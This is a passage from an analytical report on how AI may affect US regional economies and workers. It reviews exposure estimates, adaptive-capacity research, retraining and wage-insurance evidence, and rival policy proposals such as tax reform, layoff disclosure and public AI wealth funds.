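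The advice itself is more realistic. The bottom two tiers contain 122 of the 195 metro areas, where the priority is to get people using AI competently, not to become research centers. Using AI is much easier to spread than inventing it, because a business in Toledo can subscribe to the same model as a business in San Jose. Even so, use varies a lot. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that people in Washington, D.C., used its chatbot Claude 3.82 times as much as the city's population would predict, while people in Mississippi used it far less than predicted.

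*How new governors and legislators can ready their states*, Brookings' advice for those elected in November 2026, continues in this direction. It recommends building state AI economies on workforce skills and career pathways, adoption by industry, and strong physical infrastructure. The first two are mainly about people and firms using AI well.

Governors are also getting advice from the Progressive Policy Institute, whose *An AI Innovation Toolbox for Governors* (2025) compares today with the 1980s and 1990s, when governors became "economic heroes" by attracting car plants with tax incentives and training subsidies. The comparison is weakest for data centers, which employ few people once construction ends. A state that subsidizes one may see electricity demand rise without gaining much of an AI industry.

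Governors have become warier of data centers. Utah's Spencer Cox and Texas's Greg Abbott, both Republicans, have cracked down on their development, as Sloan (2026) reported in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. Moore, Maryland's Democratic governor, formed the AI group with Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, because of rising concern about AI's dangers. The recommendations in the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), published on November 22, cover safety and the division of powers between states and Washington as well as innovation. It is now harder for a governor to treat AI mostly as an industry to attract than it was in 2023.

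### The places most exposed to AI

A region's share of the AI industry is different from its workers' exposure to AI. In Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts will likely differ* (February 2025), Muro, Methkupally and Kinder mapped exposure by applying OpenAI's task ratings to the mix of jobs in each county and metro area. They put exposure at 43% in San Jose and 31% in Las Vegas. Among California counties, it ranges from 42.8% in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, to 26.7% in rural Mono County.

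Earlier automation put small towns at greatest risk, especially in the South and the industrial Midwest. But generative AI mostly affects office work, so big, highly educated cities are now the most exposed. Exposure averages 35% in highly urban counties and 30% in rural ones, a smaller gap than the one between the extremes.

It is unclear what these percentages measure. The study's text describes San Jose's 43% as the share of workers who could see generative AI change half or more of their tasks, but its method note describes an average exposure score weighted by how many people work in each occupation. The two can differ a lot. If every job in a town had 40% exposure, the average would be 40%, but no worker would reach the 50% mark.

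The method note is probably right, because these figures fall in a narrow band and averages usually vary less from place to place than shares above a cutoff do. If it is right, 43% is the average exposure of San Jose workers' jobs, and the share of workers above the 50% mark could be higher or lower. The ranking of places would probably look similar either way, but the figure is not a sound basis for estimating how many people in San Jose will need help.

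Under either reading, spreading the AI industry and protecting exposed workers are different aims that favor different places. San Jose has more AI companies than almost anywhere and some of the most exposed workers. It has little need for a research institute but may need a good deal of help for people whose jobs change, which is why the 2025 advice to Superstars mentions such help. Las Vegas faces less disruption but risks missing out on the productivity gains. Better AI skills and wider adoption would address that risk, though wider adoption would also bring some of the disruption.

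Living in a region with low average exposure to AI doesn't protect any particular worker either. A payroll clerk in Las Vegas does much the same work as one in San Jose and is just as exposed. If AI takes over that work, the clerk in Las Vegas may have a harder time, because there may be fewer other office jobs to apply for. A new AI lab in either city would be unlikely to hire these clerks.

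## Training, income support and the rival labor policies

A payroll clerk who loses a job to AI needs an income and then another job. Kinder and colleagues had few specific ideas about how government could help with either. They named workforce development, worker protections and taxation as areas for new policy, but admitted it was "not yet clear" what the solutions should be. They mentioned a right for workers not to be forced to train the AI that replaces them, and warned that lawmakers would struggle to separate good automation from bad. Their Brookings colleagues have proposed much more since, as have other think tanks, economists and AI companies.

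### Who would struggle after losing a job

To measure adaptive capacity, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, built an index. Muro is one of the colleagues. The index rates each occupation by how easily its workers could find new jobs and keep up their earnings, using four measures:

- the typical worker's savings (median net liquid wealth);
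- the share of workers aged 55 or over;
- how well the occupation's skills carry over to other jobs, with more weight on jobs that the government expects to grow;
- how densely populated the places are where its workers live.

Earlier research on layoffs supports each choice. After the Great Recession, for example, laid-off workers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find another job than those aged 35 to 44. Manning and colleagues put the four measures on a common scale, combine them into one score, and compare it with the exposure ratings the 2024 report used.

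The results are mostly reassuring. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. They include software developers, lawyers and financial managers, who tend to have savings and skills that other employers want. But 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and 86% of them are women. Office clerks, secretaries and receptionists are among the largest groups in these occupations, which also include payroll clerks.

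This also changes where help is needed. San Jose's workers are highly exposed, but many are well placed to find other work. The most vulnerable workers make up a larger share of employment in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, which have a lot of clerical jobs. That share doesn't exceed 7% in any metro area.

The 6.1 million figure is less reliable than the rest. It comes from a working paper by Manning and Aguirre (2026), *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, but the book chapter based on it gives 3.3 million. The chapter covers 300 occupations instead of 356. Its count of highly exposed workers is only 6% lower, but its count of vulnerable ones is 46% lower, so one or two big occupations probably account for most of the change. For example, there are 2.5 million office clerks, and the total would lose all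 of them if the chapter dropped that occupation or scored it slightly higher. The reassuring result, that about 70% of highly exposed workers are above the median, is nearly the same in both versions.

Manning and colleagues suggest that governments could use the index to target aid and simplify eligibility. It would work better for deciding where to put money and collect data than for deciding who gets a payment, because it scores occupations rather than individual workers. A 30-year-old office clerk with savings gets the same score as a 60-year-old clerk with none.

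It also draws on evidence from local layoffs, when related jobs were still available elsewhere. If AI reduces demand for payroll clerks, bookkeepers and secretaries at the same time, a payroll clerk gains little from having skills that carry over to the other two jobs.

### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Briggs, another co-author of the 2024 report, sorted the possible responses into four kinds in June 2026:

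- *Brakes* slow automation so that people have time to adjust. Illinois's law against replacing community college teachers with AI is one.
- *Steers* influence the choices of employers or workers. Bills in New York would tax companies that replace people, or withhold subsidies from them.
- *Buffers* cushion losses. Unemployment insurance is the familiar example, and New Jersey legislators have proposed a right to retraining.
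- *Shifts* change the role of paid work or the sharing of wealth. Several countries have run trials of a four-day week.

Suppose software lets six payroll clerks at a firm do the work of ten. A brake would delay the software. A steer might make it cheaper for the firm to keep all ten clerks and look for more clients, and a buffer would support the four who leave. With a shift to shorter hours, all ten could stay and work three days a week. But the firm would save nothing on wages if it kept them on full pay, and cutting their pay in proportion to their hours would reduce it by 40%.

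The framework is useful because people often argue about AI and jobs while trying to solve different problems, but it helps less with choosing between solutions. Briggs wants all four kinds of solution and doesn't estimate their cost, though governments have limited money and, as Briggs says, often run their existing programs badly.

Briggs criticizes training most. The United States spends little on it compared with other rich countries and gets a poor return. Most public support goes toward college for young people, with much less for apprenticeships or older workers. Briggs borrows the phrase "train-and-pray" from Tom Perez, a former labor secretary, to describe teaching people skills and hoping jobs will follow. This approach worked out badly for many laid-off factory workers.

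Briggs is interested in the Danish model of "flexicurity." Employers there can hire and fire fairly easily, but people who lose their jobs get generous benefits and active help finding or training for new ones. This protects workers' incomes instead of their particular jobs, unlike the notice periods and severance costs that Hoffman favors. American employers already have the freedom to fire, so copying Denmark would mostly mean paying for the benefits and the help with job searches and training.

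### Does retraining work?

Newer evidence on retraining is more encouraging than "train-and-pray" suggests. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues studied 1.9 million spells of job training between 2012 and 2024, all funded under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal job-training law. They compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help from the same system.

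Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found that training raised earnings for people from highly AI-exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by about $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year, in 2022–2024. They attribute the larger gain mainly to people moving into less exposed jobs, and to a lesser extent to courses in skills that complement AI.

These people chose training rather than being randomly assigned to it. They may have been more determined than others or had a particular job in mind, so some of the $12,000 could reflect who signed up rather than what they learned.

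*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), from Google DeepMind, is more pessimistic. It covers over 23 million records from the same federal system and finds that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation. Many went back to their old field. Pay often rose, but some of that increase would have happened anyway, because people tend to seek help when their earnings are unusually low.

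The two studies measure partly different things, since the DeepMind paper rates jobs by how routine they are and Hyman, Lahey and colleagues rate them by exposure to AI. A programmer who retrains as a nurse moves to a job less exposed to AI, but it may not be less routine. On earnings, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues have the stronger design, because their comparison group had also sought help and should have had much of the same natural recovery.

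Retraining therefore probably helps many of the people who take it up. But 1.9 million spells over 13 years is fewer than 150,000 a year, which is small next to even the lower estimate of 3.3 million vulnerable workers. The gains also depend on workers finding jobs that are less exposed, which could be harder if many people retrain for them at once.

### Wage insurance

When people lose a job and take a lower-paid one, wage insurance pays them part of the difference. The United States ran such a scheme within Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a program for people who lost jobs because of foreign competition. Between 2009 and 2021, more than 30,000 people received payments, averaging about $5,600 each.

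The scheme covered half the gap between old and new pay, up to $10,000 in total. Recipients had to be at least 50 and earn no more than $50,000 in the new job. They had two years to collect, from the day they started work or the day their unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first.

Suppose a 52-year-old clerk earning $48,000 had qualified. The payment would have depended on the new job and on how long it took to find, assuming the usual 26 weeks of unemployment benefits:

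| New job | Pay gap | Payment per year | Time left to collect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000, found at once | $8,000 | $4,000 | 24 months | $8,000 |
| $40,000, found after a year | $8,000 | $4,000 | 18 months | $6,000 |
| $30,000, found at once | $18,000 | $9,000 | 24 months | $10,000 (the cap) |

The clerk loses money by waiting and gets more help if the new job pays less. The scheme therefore encourages people to go back to work quickly, but it may also lead them to settle for bad jobs.

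The age limit made it possible to test this. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The two groups were otherwise very alike, but disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which could distort the results. To correct for this, the researchers measured the same difference at 50 among workers whose firms had been denied trade assistance, and subtracted it.

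Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years, they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments themselves, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from finding work sooner. There was no sign that eligible workers ended up in lower-paid jobs, but they weren't more likely to move to a new industry, as supporters had hoped they would be. The government more than recovered its costs through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment payments.

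This is strong evidence for people around 50 but much weaker evidence for 25-year-olds, who have more to gain from holding out for a job with prospects. Similar schemes have done worse elsewhere. A Canadian trial covered 75% of the pay gap but had modest effects, partly because people had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. Few people used a German scheme that required them to apply before starting the new job.

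Hyman, Kovak and Leive's findings may also not hold for a larger program, because the one they studied was too small to affect the wider labor market. If a million clerks looked harder for work, some would take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people, and the program might no longer pay for itself.

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, published in the Wall Street Journal, Solon and Gramm object more broadly to the safety net. They argue that past programs failed and that expanding them could leave millions of people idle. They have a point about the failures. The Washington think tank Equitable Growth (2026) concluded that Trade Adjustment Assistance never reached many of the workers it was meant for, although recent studies of the program have been more favorable. But idleness is a poor objection to wage insurance, which pays only people who have gone back to work.

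### Proving that AI took the job

Trade Adjustment Assistance helped workers only if the Labor Department agreed that foreign competition had caused their job losses. Investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still needed a lot of judgment to tell the effects of trade from those of automation. They approved about 61% of applications over the program's history.

A program for people displaced by AI would have the same problem. *Resilient by Design* proposes one that would extend unemployment benefits and offer retraining and wage insurance. An income guarantee would follow if AI causes lasting, widespread unemployment. Someone would have to decide whether AI was responsible when a firm installs new software, loses a client and lays off four clerks in the same month. The clerks need the same help either way, which is a good reason to cover all layoffs.

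Unemployment insurance already provides income support, but with gaps. States run it, fund it mainly through payroll taxes, and decide how much it pays and for how long. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, applicants must have earned enough over a set period, usually 12 months. This requirement excludes many of the young people whom employers never hired.

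Governments still need to know how AI is affecting jobs, even if individual benefits don't depend on it. The bipartisan AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in Congress, would require disclosure of AI-related layoffs, and several states have similar bills. These would cost little and could improve on current trackers, which rely on indirect signs of AI's role. But employers would be reporting on their own motives. Briggs notes that some are accused of "AI washing," or blaming AI for cuts that result from hiring too many people. Others might prefer not to disclose that they replaced staff with AI. Layoff reports would also miss jobs that companies never advertised.

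### How the rival plans differ

The main proposals deal with different problems, so many of them could operate together:

| Measure | Problem | What sets it off | Who pays | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Skills that employers no longer want | Enrolling in a course | Mostly taxpayers | Training millions at once |
| Wage insurance | Lower pay after a layoff | Taking a worse-paid job | Government, at least at first | Younger workers and mass layoffs |
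| Tax reform | Incentives to replace people | Choosing between staff and software | Depends on which taxes change | Whether employers would respond |
| Capital accounts or a wealth fund | AI wealth going to a few owners | Nothing; everyone gets a share | Depends on where the shares come from | How much people would receive |
| Layoff disclosure | Poor information | An AI-related layoff | Employers, who do the reporting | Whether reports would be accurate |

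Retraining has the most political support. It is the centerpiece of the Trump administration's policy on AI and jobs, and the center-left group Third Way also puts it first, calling skills "the most powerful defense against technological disruption" in its *AI Disruption Plan*. Gina Raimondo, who was President Biden's commerce secretary, wants training programs to show better results. She and Paul Ryan, the former Republican House Speaker, lead the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, which plans to produce policy playbooks over the next year for several possible futures.

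The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want to act before workers lose their jobs. They think AI development leans too far toward automation, according to MIT Sloan's summary of an earlier memo. In a paper for the Hamilton Project, which is also part of Brookings, they propose using government purchasing, investment and taxes to encourage AI that makes workers more valuable. American employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software, and the economists want the tax code to treat labor and capital more evenly.

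This avoids having to sort good automation from bad, because employers would face the same rules whatever they used AI for. The effect could be small, though. An employer pays about $3,700 in payroll tax on a clerk earning $48,000. If software can do the job for $5,000 a year, abolishing the tax won't save the clerk's job. The tax matters more where the worker and the software cost about the same, or where a firm could use AI either to cut staff or to do more with the staff it has.

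Robert Litan, an economist who was already proposing wage insurance in the 1980s, now argues for "transition insurance" against disruption from AI. He estimates its cost in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, while most rival proposals have no cost estimate. Such a plan probably has to be public or compulsory, because people who expect to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy private insurance, which would push up its price until others dropped out. Hyman, Kovak and Leive think this helps explain why nobody sells wage insurance now.

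In *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, Equitable Growth also argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for delay. That is more convincing for measures that would be worth having anyway, such as better unemployment insurance, than for expensive programs that make sense only if millions of people lose their jobs.

AI companies have gone furthest in proposing to share wealth directly. In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework for outcomes ranging from modest growth to an economy that doubles in size while wages collapse. It includes wage insurance and what the company calls "universal pre-distributive capital accounts," which would give every American assets of their own. In a white paper, OpenAI describes a fund that would give the public a stake in AI companies, without endorsing a specific proposal. Both companies have an obvious interest in making AI more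 popular, but that doesn't make their ideas bad.

These ideas would reach people whom the other programs miss, including graduates who never got a first job, but the payments could be small. If a public fund owned $1 trillion of AI shares and paid out 4% a year, each of the roughly 340 million Americans would get about $120 a year, compared with the $4,000 a year that wage insurance would have paid the clerk who moved to a $40,000 job. A fund could replace a lost salary only if it were many times larger, and it would probably get that large only if AI made its owners enormously rich.
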